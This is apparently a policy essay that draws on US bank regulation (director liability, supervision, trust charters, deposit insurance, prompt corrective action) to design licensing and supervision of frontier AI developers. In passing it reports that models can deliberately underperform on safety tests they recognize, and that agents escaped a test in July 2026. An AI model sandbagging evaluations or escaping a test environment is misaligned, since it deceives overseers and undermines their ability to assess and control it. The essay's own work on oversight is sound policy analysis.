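The most unusual provision is Section 93 of the U.S. Code, *Violation of provisions of chapter*. If directors knowingly violate the National Bank Act, or knowingly let the bank's staff do so, the bank forfeits all its rights as a national bank. The Comptroller must first sue and persuade a federal court that the violation occurred. Directors who took part or assented are also personally liable for the damage to the bank, its shareholders "or any other person".

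Those last words give outsiders a claim against directors that they would not have under ordinary corporate law. Suppose a bank has $100 million in capital. Federal law generally limits an unsecured loan to one borrower to 15 percent of that, or $15 million. If the directors knowingly approve a $25 million loan and the borrower defaults, they may have to pay personally for the resulting losses, including losses to people who are not shareholders.

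The claim is narrow, however. In *Yates v. Jones National Bank* (1907), outsiders sued the directors of a failed Nebraska bank over false official reports, and the Supreme Court held that the directors were liable only if their violation was in effect intentional, not merely careless. Section 93 also does not apply to a decision that is reckless but breaks no rule in the Act. It gives the public a remedy when directors knowingly break the rules, but it imposes no general duty on directors to protect the public.

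An AI law could copy this quite easily by letting people harmed by a model sue any director who knowingly let the company breach its license. Directors would then have a personal reason not to allow breaches, although none could pay for more than a tiny part of the damage from a catastrophe.

### Removal, bans and fines

Regulators can act against directors without waiting for a victim to sue. Under 12 U.S.C. § 1818, they can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice or comply with a written condition of its approval. They can also remove a director and ban that person from the whole industry. The maximum fine ranges from $5,000 a day to $1 million a day for the worst knowing violations, before adjustment for inflation.

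A ban requires proof of misconduct, such as breaking the law or breaching a fiduciary duty. According to the FDIC's *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions*, the misconduct must also have caused a probable loss or other damage to the bank, threatened its depositors' interests, or benefited the person responsible. And that person must have been dishonest or shown willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety or soundness.

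The law goes beyond ordinary corporate duties because it protects depositors, who are not stockholders. But regulators could not ban a director who endangered other people if the director gained nothing from it and the bank and its depositors were unharmed. This gap matters little in banking, where reckless management usually hurts the bank, but it would matter a great deal in AI, where a company might profit from a release that harmed others. An AI licensing law would need to include harm to the public among the harms that can justify a ban.

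Directors can contest a ban, but the agency itself holds the first hearing. In 2026, a federal appeals court unanimously ruled that the FDIC had not violated the right to a jury trial by seeking a ban and a fine in an in-house proceeding, the ABA Banking Journal reported.

### State law still sets the standard of care

State law determines how careful the directors of a federally chartered bank must be, subject to a federal minimum. The Supreme Court ruled this way in *Atherton v. FDIC* (1997), a case about City Federal, a federally chartered savings bank that failed in 1989. Federal authorities sued its former directors and officers over bad loans and argued for a uniform federal standard under which ordinary carelessness was enough for liability. The defendants relied on a 1989 statute that mentioned only gross negligence, a much more serious failure of care. The Court held that the statute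 sets a minimum, so a state may demand more care from directors but cannot excuse gross negligence.

The ruling fits an old pattern of state law governing much of what national banks do. In 1869 the Supreme Court said that national banks were governed "far more by the laws of the State than of the nation", a passage that the Oregon Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2026) quotes in a dispute with the OCC over mortgage escrow accounts. OCC regulations also let a national bank adopt Delaware's corporate governance rules where they don't conflict with federal banking law.

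The federal minimum still exposes directors to greater personal risk. Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, including gross negligence, and many companies do. That protection fails when the FDIC takes over a failed bank and sues as its receiver, and the FDIC has no interest in sparing the directors. But the FDIC is largely pursuing the bank's own claims, which still rest on a duty that directors owe to the bank.

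If Congress created an AI charter and left out directors' duties, Delaware law would probably still govern those duties. Congress could set a minimum standard like the one for bank directors in a sentence or two, but it would have to decide who could sue. When a bank fails, its receiver can sue the directors, but an AI developer whose model had caused a disaster for others might still be in business under the same directors.

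### How a trust charter became a crypto charter

A demanding charter can become ineffective if companies can get a less demanding one instead. Since 2025, crypto companies have sought one such alternative, the national trust charter. A trust company may manage clients' property in their interest, as a fiduciary, or hold it for safekeeping, which bankers call custody. In 1978 Congress confirmed that the OCC could charter national banks whose operations were limited to "those of a trust company and activities related thereto". There are about 60 of these banks, and most have no deposit insurance.

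A trust charter gives a company many of the advantages of being a national bank with fewer of the obligations. According to American Banker, the holder avoids deposit insurance and the capital rules for full banks, and its parent can keep its commercial businesses. In December 2025 the OCC conditionally approved five applications over the objections of the Independent Community Bankers of America, a trade group for small banks (ICBA, 2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter that the OCC had approved at least nine for crypto companies by May 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses OCC on Approval of Special Charters for Crypto Companies*, 2026).

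The OCC also changed its regulation, which had referred to banks that limited themselves to "fiduciary activities". From April 2026 the regulation used the broader phrase from the 1978 law. The OCC argues that Congress would have written "fiduciary" if it had meant that, and that trust banks have long done non-fiduciary work. They hold nearly $2 trillion in custody accounts, which the agency generally regards as non-fiduciary. The OCC says the new wording neither expands nor contracts its authority.

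The industry adds that banking has always changed and that the OCC has always adapted its charters. The Digital Chamber, a crypto trade group, cites interstate banking and electronic payments as examples. The new banks are still regulated. Law360's *OCC Finalizes Stablecoin Rules* reported that the OCC has finalized more than 700 pages of rules for issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. Zaring favors a range of limited charters because they would increase competition and bring more firms under supervision, though he warns that crypto exchanges may be too risky to include.

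Critics accept that a trust bank may do some custody work but object to one that does little else. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors argues in *National Bank Chartering* (2026) that fiduciary work must predominate and that Congress did not give the OCC "choose your own adventure" authority. It says the OCC's reasoning would allow the agency to charter a "bank" that only ran a courier service or processed data. The OCC's regulation currently prevents this by requiring any special-purpose bank outside the trust category to take deposits, pay checks or lend money. But the OCC wrote that requirement in 2003 and could try to remove it.

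The ICBA argues that a company could reproduce much of a bank without a bank's obligations by combining activities that might each be lawful alone. The company could manage the reserves behind a stablecoin, keep them at the Federal Reserve and offer customers a dollar product that works like a bank account (American Banker, *ICBA urges OCC to halt Kraken parent's trust charter bid*).

Both groups have interests at stake, since small banks would face new competitors and state regulators would lose companies they now oversee. The OCC argues convincingly that "trust" and "fiduciary" need not mean the same thing. Its position is weaker on how much fiduciary work a trust bank must do, because it declined to set any minimum and said it would judge activities case by case. That leaves the agency a great deal of discretion, and the applicants it has preliminarily approved include World Liberty Financial,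 a crypto company with ties to the Trump family, according to Law360's *Trump-Backed Crypto Co. Gets Initial OK For Bank Charter*.

On October 2, 2026, the ICBA sued the OCC, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority (Williams, 2026, *ICBA sues OCC over trust charters*). Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. Sanneh (2026), in *Post-Chevron landscape gives trust bank challengers the edge*, writes that this change makes the banks' case easier and that the suit threatens 21 charters.

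### Who would count as an AI company?

The dispute suggests that Congress should write the core of an AI charter into the statute. If the law covered companies engaged in "frontier AI and related activities", a regulator friendly to the industry could create a lighter charter for firms that supposedly did only the related activities, and a hostile regulator could stretch the phrase to cover a software company that only used another company's model. Courts would settle the meaning years later, after companies had built their businesses around one reading.

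A better definition would list the activities that require a charter, such as training a model above a certain capability, substantially modifying one or running one for internal research. It would also specify whether a lighter charter could exist and what its holder could never do. Officials would still need some power to update the list, because a fixed definition of frontier AI would soon be out of date. Congress could let them add activities freely but require a new law to remove one.

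The ICBA's argument about combinations also applies to AI. One company might train a model, a second might adapt it and a third might run it for customers, each staying outside the definition. Treating companies under common control as one, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would catch a developer that split itself into subsidiaries, but not three separately owned companies that worked together under contract. To cover them, the definition would have to take into account what they jointly produced.

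Congress would also have to decide which company in a corporate group needed the charter. Large banks are usually subsidiaries of holding companies, and a duty that fell only on the subsidiary's directors might have little effect if the parent's board controlled their budget and could replace them.

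## How does continuous supervision work, and has it restrained banks?

Supervision is continuing oversight by officials who can see inside a firm and have discretion to order changes. After a bank opens, examiners usually inspect it every year, and at the largest banks they work all year round. They can object to a practice even if it breaks no rule, which would be useful for the many decisions inside an AI lab that are hard to put into rules.

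### From a private warning to a public order

In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight most important bank holding companies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) tends to station examiners permanently in large banks' offices, whereas British regulators mostly work from their own. Supervisors' access matters more than their location, because they can read loan files and internal risk reports that investors never see, and they regularly question managers about their decisions.

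When supervisors find a problem, they usually raise it with the bank in private first. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) describes the steps at the Federal Reserve. Supervisors give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). If something specific is wrong, they send a "matter requiring attention", a confidential notice of what the managers and board must fix. The bank draws up a plan with a timetable, which the supervisors approve and track. If the bank is too slow, they can fine it or issue a formal order, which the Federal Reserve publishes. They can also restrict its growth, dividends and mergers.

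The notice carries no immediate penalty, but a bank has good reasons to obey it. A low rating makes deposit insurance more expensive and means the bank needs approval to change its directors or senior managers, according to *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) by Daniel Tarullo, a law professor and former Federal Reserve governor. Tarullo adds that banks may become considerably more diligent when they want permission for a merger.

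Until 1966, federal officials had few options between warning a bank and closing it or ending its deposit insurance. They often held back because closing a bank also reduces the credit available to its customers. That year Congress let them issue binding orders and remove bank officials. An AI regulator that could only warn a lab or revoke its license would face the same difficulty as bank regulators did before 1966.

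### Why a bank can obey the rules and still be in danger

Officials cannot measure a bank's risk of failure the way they can measure a factory's smoke. Tarullo explains that they regulate substitutes instead, such as capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. A bank can meet these requirements while becoming riskier. For example, early international rules required capital against credit lines only if they lasted more than a year, so banks offered many that lasted just under a year. An examiner inside the bank can notice this and object long before anyone rewrites the rule.

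The same reasoning applies strongly to AI. A computing-power threshold measures danger even more crudely than a capital ratio measures a bank's risk of failure. Safety tests measure danger better, but researchers have shown that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognize. Someone with access to the lab's records has a better chance of noticing that a model passed for the wrong reason.

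### How supervisors would oversee an AI lab

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organization GovAI, Wills proposes a conditional ban. The law would prohibit developers from activities such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. This amounts to a license whose main condition is accepting supervision.

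Supervisors would start with regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then ask for more information, read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at any level. Wills expects supervisors at first to spread good safety practices from one lab to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a license. They would also learn about unannounced models that a lab was using internally. A supervisor might have ordered changes to the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, but only if it had thought to ask about the test.

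This access would also help officials catch a rushing lab often enough for a penalty to deter it, which outsiders would be unlikely to do by reading what labs publish.

Annual visits would be too rare for companies that change their models every few months. Regulators supervise the largest banks and nuclear plants continuously, assigning each company a permanent team that follows only that company and gets to know its technology, managers and habits. This is expensive, so it makes sense only in industries, such as frontier AI, where accidents would do great damage and there are few companies to watch.

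Such a team would mainly judge how well the developer managed its own risks, and would sometimes investigate further, perhaps by repeating a safety test that had produced a surprising result. It would need logs of what the models had done and access to versions without the usual safeguards. It would seldom need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. If the team had to study a model's internal workings, it could do so at the developer's offices so that no copy left the building.

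### Warning signs across the whole industry

A team that studies one lab may overlook a danger that is growing at all of them. Critics said the same of bank supervision after the 2008 financial crisis, and regulators responded by testing how banks would cope with the same shock. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes something similar for models that labs use internally. Labs and outside researchers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would look for patterns, such as the same method defeating safeguards at two labs.

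Mehta would also score each model on three measures. One of them, "effective compute-at-risk", multiplies the computing power used in training by the model's autonomy and its reach, each expressed as a fraction of the industry leader's so far. A model trained with 10^26 operations that was half as autonomous as the leader and had a fifth of its reach would score 10^26 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 10^25.

Another measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to independent testers and those with better access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, 500 hours through an ordinary interface count the same as 100 hours with full access. The last measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A model with high compute-at-risk, too little testing or low consistency would face stricter isolation, slower deployment and more audits.

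A separate "Capability Surge Index" would track how quickly the combined compute-at-risk of the leading labs was rising. If it rose fast, officials would have to decide publicly whether to tighten the controls on everyone. But if every lab's models became twice as autonomous without using more computing power, the combined total would not move, because the leader's autonomy score would still be 1. Mehta adds results from dangerous-capability tests and trends on standard benchmarks, which would have to catch that change. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot, and neither of the federal bodies Mehta suggests for running it can currently force labs to report.

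In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the full paper behind the GovAI proposal, Wills says governments should supervise an industry only where no other approach can meet the objective, where the objective justifies giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could work. Experience with bank supervision is most useful for judging the last condition.

### What happened when the supervisors quit

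Supervisors pay the most attention to the riskiest banks, so simply comparing closely supervised banks with others could make supervision look harmful. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) studied a case in which most supervisors left for a reason unrelated to the risks their institutions were taking. The institutions were savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly lent them out as home mortgages. In 1983 the regional office that supervised thrifts in five southern and southwestern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 quit instead of moving, and those who stayed included only two field supervisors, who had to divide almost 500 thrifts between them.

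For about two years, these thrifts had to follow the same federal rules as before, but hardly anyone checked that they did. Kandrac and Schlusche compared the federally chartered ones with similar thrifts elsewhere, before and after the move. The share of assets in riskier property investments rose by about 3.5 percentage points more in the unsupervised district, after adjusting for local conditions, and the gap exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. Thrifts there also grew 15 to 21 percent more. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because of accounting devices, without which the ratios fell by about 1 point relative to other thrifts.

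Early in 1986 the other districts promised 250 staff for a six-week inspection campaign, and the additional risk-taking stopped when the staff arrived. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse in supervision caused about 24 extra failures and cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion.

The district included Texas, but two comparisons suggest that the oil boom and bust did not cause the change. Comparable commercial banks in the same district, which had different supervisors, showed no such change. Thrifts in Arkansas, where oil mattered little, also took on more risk than those in neighboring Missouri. The estimate of extra failures is much rougher than the finding about risk, and thrifts of that period had unusually strong reasons to take risks, because they had little capital left and Congress had just allowed them into new kinds of lending.

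This is strong evidence that supervision restrains companies. Directors' legal duties were not enough to prevent the extra risk, even though the thrifts had boards throughout and those duties did not change when the supervisors left. But the directors owed these ordinary duties to the thrift, so the episode does not show what effect a duty to the public would have had.

### Does more supervision help?

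Hirtle and colleagues studied a less extreme difference in supervision. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and the largest banks in each get extra attention. A bank can therefore receive more supervision than an equally large bank elsewhere because the other banks in its district are smaller. The five largest banks in a district received 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than banks of similar size outside the top five, according to a summary of early results in Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog.

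At the banks that received more supervisory attention, bad loans made up a 15 to 25 percent smaller share of lending, and earnings were steadier. The estimates imply that 20 percent more supervisory hours would make earnings 9 to 10 percent less volatile. These banks did not grow significantly more slowly or earn less. Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that being a big bank in a small market might itself make a bank safer, and that they could not observe the quality of supervision.

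Lowering risk without reducing profit is good news for bank regulators, but people worry about a somewhat different kind of restraint in AI, where a lab that holds back a leading model may give up a great deal of money. The thrifts are a closer comparison, since they grew faster once nobody was supervising them.

The choice of supervisor also matters. A 2014 comparison by Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, cited by Hirtle and colleagues, found persistent differences in how state and federal examiners rated banks. According to Kandrac and Schlusche's summary of the results, banks put off correcting problems until the stricter examiners arrived. If state and federal officials took turns enforcing an AI license, labs could also delay corrections until the stricter officials' turn. The comparison found no relationship between the number of examiners and their leniency, which suggests that hiring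 more staff would not by itself make a lenient agency strict.

Most of this research comes from economists at the agencies that supervise banks, because few others can see confidential ratings. Kandrac and Schlusche worked at the Federal Reserve Board, and Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser at the New York Fed. These affiliations are a reason for some caution, although the thrift study used financial reports and looked at supervisors from a different agency.

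### How examiners missed the danger at Silicon Valley Bank

Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, 2023. It had quadrupled in size within a few years by serving start-ups and technology companies. Ninety-four percent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45 percent for the industry, so its depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

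The capital rules let a bank of its size ignore those losses unless it sold the bonds. At the end of 2022 it reported $15 billion in equity and was comfortably above the legal minimum for capital, but at market prices its equity was minus $3 billion. Supervisors are there to find risks like this that the rules miss.

Tarullo's account draws on official reviews and on supervisory records that the Federal Reserve, unusually, published. The examiners concentrated on the bank's procedures for managing its cash and paid too little attention to how vulnerable it was. In July 2022 the bank lacked the cash buffer that its own stress test called for. The examiners did nothing, perhaps because they accepted the managers' explanation that the shortfall was merely "operational". When the bank's risk models gave unfavorable results, it changed their assumptions rather than its practices, and the examiners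 were slow to respond. The bank had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after that. Signature Bank and First Republic Bank also failed that spring. All three were among the country's 30 largest banks.

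Bank failures are a biased sample of supervisors' work, since nobody publishes a report when an examiner prevents one. Still, the danger at Silicon Valley Bank was familiar. Rising interest rates had ruined many thrifts in the 1980s, and bank analysts could see the bond losses in 2022. A supervisor of AI developers would often have to recognize dangers without precedent.

### Why supervisors act late

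Tarullo thinks such failures will recur even under leaders who want strict supervision. When an agency's leaders worry about a risk, they add it to the examiners' list of priorities. Examiners are safe from criticism if they work through the list, but if they spend weeks on an unlisted problem, they may neglect something their superiors care about. Tarullo has asked many supervisors whether fear of a later failure changes this calculation. They mostly replied that a failure was unlikely and far off, whereas displeasing the leadership would hurt their careers at once.

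An agency's leaders can also weaken supervision by demanding more proof before an examiner may take formal action. The inspector general's report suggests that this happened with Silicon Valley Bank. Outsiders would seldom notice, because the process is confidential.

Political pressure also discourages strict supervision. In 2006 regulators proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed over the next several years, many after heavy losses on such loans. A proposal to slow AI would probably meet similar complaints until something went wrong.

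Tarullo concludes that supervision is useful but less reliable than the system around it assumes. He finds that it benefits safety where leaders encourage it, and he thinks that replacing it with much higher capital requirements would either severely restrict lending or drive it to unregulated firms.

### Capture, pay and arbitrary power

The usual fear about supervisors is capture, in which they come to serve the industry they oversee, perhaps because they hope for a job at a bank or adopt the outlook of people they see every day. Tarullo doubts that hopes of a job explain much, because a bank has more use for a rigorous examiner than for a pliable one. He cites research that found banks hire supervisors mainly for their expertise when enforcement gets tougher. That is mildly reassuring for AI, although an examiner who wanted to stay in the field would have only a handful of labs to choose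 from.

Agencies try to prevent capture by moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait before they can work for a company they oversaw, and examining one issue at several companies at once. However, rotation loses some of the knowledge that justified a dedicated team.

Pay is a more serious problem. Wills replies that a government can offer talented people a chance to serve the public and authority over important decisions. This will attract some people, but bank regulators have struggled with a smaller pay gap than the one Thomas describes. The FDIC partly blamed its poor oversight of Signature on trouble filling the team and a lack of suitable skills. Bank agencies already fund themselves without annual appropriations. Fees from the labs could similarly pay for higher salaries, but Congress would have to permit this. Tarullo suggests that AI could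 help by flagging problems for examiners, who would have to record what they did about each one. A supervisor of AI labs might then depend on software made by the companies it supervises.

Wills accepts that discretion can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions. He would limit supervisors to the most capable developers and the most serious risks, and have them begin with informal guidance. Tarullo says bank supervisors should protect the level of safety the rules aim for without secretly raising it. That limit would be of little use in AI until someone wrote such rules. Before then, supervisors would decide for themselves how much risk the public should bear, as bank supervisors in effect did in the 1960s.

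Mehta worries that a government could use safety reports to spy on labs, demand hidden access to their models or punish a company that has fallen out of favor. The secret negotiations of summer 2026 make this worry plausible. The proposed remedies include legal limits on the use of reported data, court review and an expiry date after which the system would lapse unless Congress renewed it. Companies can complain when a supervisor is too harsh, but the public usually learns that a supervisor was too lenient only after the damage is done.

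### The retreat from bank supervision in 2026

The United States is narrowing the system that AI proposals would copy. On August 27, 2026, the OCC and FDIC adopted a joint rule that defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal ground for many orders against banks. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) explains that the practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudence. It must also either have already done harm or be likely, if it continues, to materially harm the bank's finances or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The rule took effect on November 2.

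The FDIC and OCC rule also makes it harder for examiners to issue private warnings and directs them to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies and processes, according to Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The Fed had already changed its ratings so that a large bank can count as "well managed" even if its governance is deficient, and in October 2025 it announced plans to cut its supervisory staff by 30 percent.

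Tarullo calls the focus on material financial risks "badly misguided", though part of the argument for it is reasonable. He agrees that examiners have pestered banks over minor matters and insisted on standard procedures where a bank's own worked just as well. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners fussed over process while the financial danger grew. But the bank's lack of a risk officer and its altered models were also failures of process, and they came before the collapse.

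Presidential control adds to the uncertainty. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect the heads of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal. Tarullo expects the reasoning to apply to the OCC and FDIC, though a companion case appears to exempt the Federal Reserve. An AI supervisor inside an ordinary agency would probably answer to the president, who might favor fast growth before the next election over longer-term safety.

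### What an AI supervisor would lack

Bank examiners can judge risk from a balance sheet. Kandrac and Schlusche could see in the thrifts' accounts that risk had risen, and anyone who knew the price of the bonds Silicon Valley Bank held could work out that it was insolvent. Mehta points out that AI capability has no such accounts to audit and no market in which creditors continually reprice a lab's risk. An AI supervisor would have to rely much more on the quality of a lab's testing, security and internal warnings. A standard that treats process as secondary, as the new bank rule does, would therefore remove most of what the supervisor could act on.

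AI supervisors would also have less time to act than bank supervisors. A bad loan may take years to default, but Mehta expects AI capabilities to change within weeks or quarters. The eight months between the failure of Silicon Valley Bank's cash buffer and the bank's collapse would be a long delay for an AI lab. Central banks can also lend to sound banks during a panic, but there is no equivalent remedy once a dangerous AI system has spread.

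Frontier AI developers would be easier to supervise than banks in one respect, because there are far fewer of them. Tarullo thinks the Federal Reserve's elaborate program for the eight largest banks may be better at finding new risks, but that there could never be enough skilled staff to extend it to thousands of others. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers, so the government could supervise all of them with a program like the Fed's.

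Regulators would need to reconsider whether supervision of AI labs should be confidential. Confidential warnings help keep bank depositors calm, but AI labs have no depositors, and a lab privately ordered to slow down could not tell whether its rivals had received the same order. Supervisors would reduce that doubt by examining every lab on the same question at the same time and later publishing what they had required of each. Tarullo warns that publication could lead supervisors to rely on informal conversations that leave no record, so the law would also need to require them to put their orders in writing.

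## What does deposit insurance buy, and what could be offered to an AI developer?

The FDIC promises to repay a failed bank's customers, usually up to $250,000 each. This gives the bank cheap funding, because customers accept low interest on money they know is safe. It also makes the funding stable, because insured customers have little reason to join a panic, unlike the depositors of Silicon Valley Bank, who were mostly uninsured.

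The promise also removes customers' reason to care what the bank does with their money. Suppose a bank has $95 million in insured deposits and $5 million from its owners, and can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $20 million or losing $25 million. On average the bet loses $2.5 million. But the owners gain $20 million if it succeeds and lose only their $5 million if it fails, because the insurer covers the other $20 million. On average, the owners gain $7.5 million. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Uninsured customers might have responded by demanding higher interest or withdrawing their money, but insured customers have no reason to, so the government imposes conditions on the bank instead.

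### Conditions, premiums and deadlines

Before it insures a bank, the FDIC must consider seven factors listed in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*. Five bear on whether the bank will cost the insurance fund money: its financial history, its capital, its earnings prospects, the character of its managers and the risk it presents to the fund. Another is whether the bank's legal powers fit the purposes of the insurance law. Only one, the "convenience and needs of the community", concerns the people the bank serves. The law also requires the FDIC's board to give specific written reasons, based on these factors, whenever it refuses to insure a bank. An AI licensing law could easily require a regulator to give such reasons when it refuses a developer a license.

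Insured banks pay premiums into the fund. Until 1993 they all paid the same rate, however reckless they were. The rate now depends on risk, which the FDIC judges partly from examiners' ratings and from capital categories like those in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Assessment pricing methods*. If a safe bank paid 0.05 percent a year and a risky one 0.30 percent, the risky bank would pay an extra $25 million a year on every $10 billion. That discourages some risk, but a bank that expects to earn $100 million from a gamble will still take it.

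Congress added a stronger protection in 1991, after regulators had let many insolvent thrifts stay open and lose more money. Under prompt corrective action, regulators must take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls. The simplest measure of that capital is the leverage ratio, roughly the owners' capital divided by total assets.

| Category | Leverage ratio | Capital of a bank with $1 billion in assets | Main consequences |
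|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | $50 million or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | $40 million to $50 million | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | Below $40 million | No dividends, limits on growth, recovery plan due within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | Below $30 million | Regulators normally force a share sale or merger, and may dismiss directors |
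| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less, on a slightly different measure | $20 million or less | Regulators normally take over the bank within 90 days |

A bank must also pass three tests that give more weight to riskier assets, according to *Capital measures and capital categories* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules. Regulators can treat a bank as one category lower when its condition is unsafe for other reasons, but they cannot place it in the lowest category this way. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a manual for the agency's staff, adds that the company controlling an undercapitalized bank must guarantee the bank's recovery plan. The U.S. Code limits that guarantee to 5 percent of the bank's assets.

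Once a bank is significantly undercapitalized, regulators may order it to dismiss any director who had served for more than 180 days before it became undercapitalized. They don't have to prove misconduct, as they would to ban a director from the industry. A dismissed director who wants the job back must prove that returning would materially strengthen the bank. The rule gives directors a strong personal reason to protect the bank's capital, but its stated purpose is to limit the insurance fund's losses, and it gives directors no duty to anyone else.

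### The bank that skipped two categories

Republic First Bank of Philadelphia more than doubled its branches between 2013 and 2021, often attracting depositors with above-market interest rates. Its leverage ratio was 7.54 percent at the end of 2019, 5.27 percent at the end of 2022 and 4.43 percent a year later. Its reported capital position declined slowly from "well capitalized" to "adequately capitalized".

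The bonds that Republic First Bank held had lost hundreds of millions of dollars in value. As at Silicon Valley Bank, its capital ratios did not count those losses unless it had to sell. In April 2024 the Federal Reserve told the bank not to count on emergency credit to refinance $660 million in loans due that August. The bank then had to concede that it would probably need to sell bonds, and it recognized losses of about $500 million. Its leverage ratio immediately fell to minus 3.97 percent, and Pennsylvania closed it on April 26. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Republic First Bank* (2024) reports an estimated loss to the insurance fund of $667 million.

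The bank was never in either of the two categories that were supposed to trigger a rescue plan or a change of management. The only new restriction it faced before it collapsed was that it needed permission to take deposits through brokers. It asked to use an arrangement that spreads large deposits among several banks so that insurance covers all of the money, and the FDIC agreed, hoping to prevent a run. Between mid-2023 and early 2024, the deposits that the insurance fund would have to cover rose from about $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The FDIC Office of Inspector General found that the agency's procedure for approving these requests did not require it to weigh the added risk to the fund. The officials had a sensible reason to keep depositors calm, but their approval made the public's insurer responsible for more of a failing bank's deposits.

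Quick action does not always help either. Orrick describes a small bank where, on December 23, 2024, the FDIC learned of $6.9 million in unresolved transactions. Examiners found at least $20.7 million in customers' certificates of deposit missing from the bank's main records. Regulators took over the bank 25 days after the first discovery, but the fund lost about $28 million, or 62 percent of the bank's assets.

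A bank's capital usually falls only after trouble has begun. *Bank Supervision* (2024), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, concludes that prompt corrective action has not achieved its goal of preventing widespread losses to the fund. It recommends that Congress add earlier triggers, such as poor management or too much exposure to interest rates. As of February 2026, Congress had not done so.

Automatic consequences would still be useful for AI, because they make it harder for a supervisor to delay out of caution or under political pressure. The trigger would have to come well before any harm. For example, a developer that had no head of security for 60 days, or left a serious safety finding uncorrected for 30 days, could lose permission to start new training runs until it fixed the problem. Officials can verify both conditions without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. A developer could satisfy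 the first rule by appointing a weak head of security, so the rules could supplement supervisors' judgment but not replace it.

### Lending in return for public support

Congress has also used public support for banks to justify a duty that does little to protect the insurance fund. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 requires regulators to assess how well each bank meets the credit needs of its whole community, including poorer neighborhoods, within the limits of safe operation. They grade the bank and consider its record when it applies to merge or open a branch. Senator William Proxmire, who sponsored the law, argued that a bank charter brings economic benefits and that the public may fairly ask for something in return.

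One objection is that banks already pay for their insurance through premiums, so they owe nothing further if the premiums cover the risk. Competition may also force banks to pass the benefit on to customers through better interest rates, leaving them with the duty and little extra profit. Credit unions also have federal deposit insurance, yet the Act does not cover them, which is hard to explain if insurance is the source of the duty.

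Defenders can answer that premiums have never captured the full value of government backing. In 2023 the government protected even the uninsured depositors of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, and later charged other banks for much of the cost. But this only shows that banks owe the public something, not why they should pay in loans to poorer neighborhoods instead of in higher premiums. The better explanation is that banks had refused to lend in many of those neighborhoods, often because of the residents' race, and Congress wanted them to stop.

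The Act also did not change bank directors' legal duties. Even though public support was generous and Congress wanted a broad public benefit, it relied on grading banks and giving regulators some leverage over mergers. A community that thinks a bank has neglected it can object to a merger, but the Act gives it no right to sue the directors.

### What does an AI developer want?

An AI license could offer a similar trade only if developers valued the benefit and had to accept the duties to get it. Exemption from state AI laws (preemption) would probably attract them. Current state laws are fairly light, so much of the exemption's value would come from blocking stricter ones later. But if Congress exempted every AI company, it could no longer offer the exemption in return for accepting the duties. It would also have removed the state laws, the only binding rules on frontier developers, before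 finding out whether the federal rules worked.

Public computing power would help universities and small companies more than the leading labs. Financing a single data center for Meta took a $27 billion loan, according to *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a plan by the think tank New Consensus for dealing with failed banks and AI companies. Faster permits might be more useful. Some researchers have suggested easing federal permitting for large computing clusters that meet strict cybersecurity standards. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) considers this achievable. Faster permits fit well with a security requirement because both apply to the same building. But they would give the government less influence once the building was finished.

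Contracts would give the government continuing influence over AI developers, because agencies can require safety measures from their suppliers. But a company with enough private customers could decline the contracts. An agency that relied on a lab's model for important work might also be reluctant to cut the lab off for breaking the rules.

### Ball's trade of lawsuits for certification

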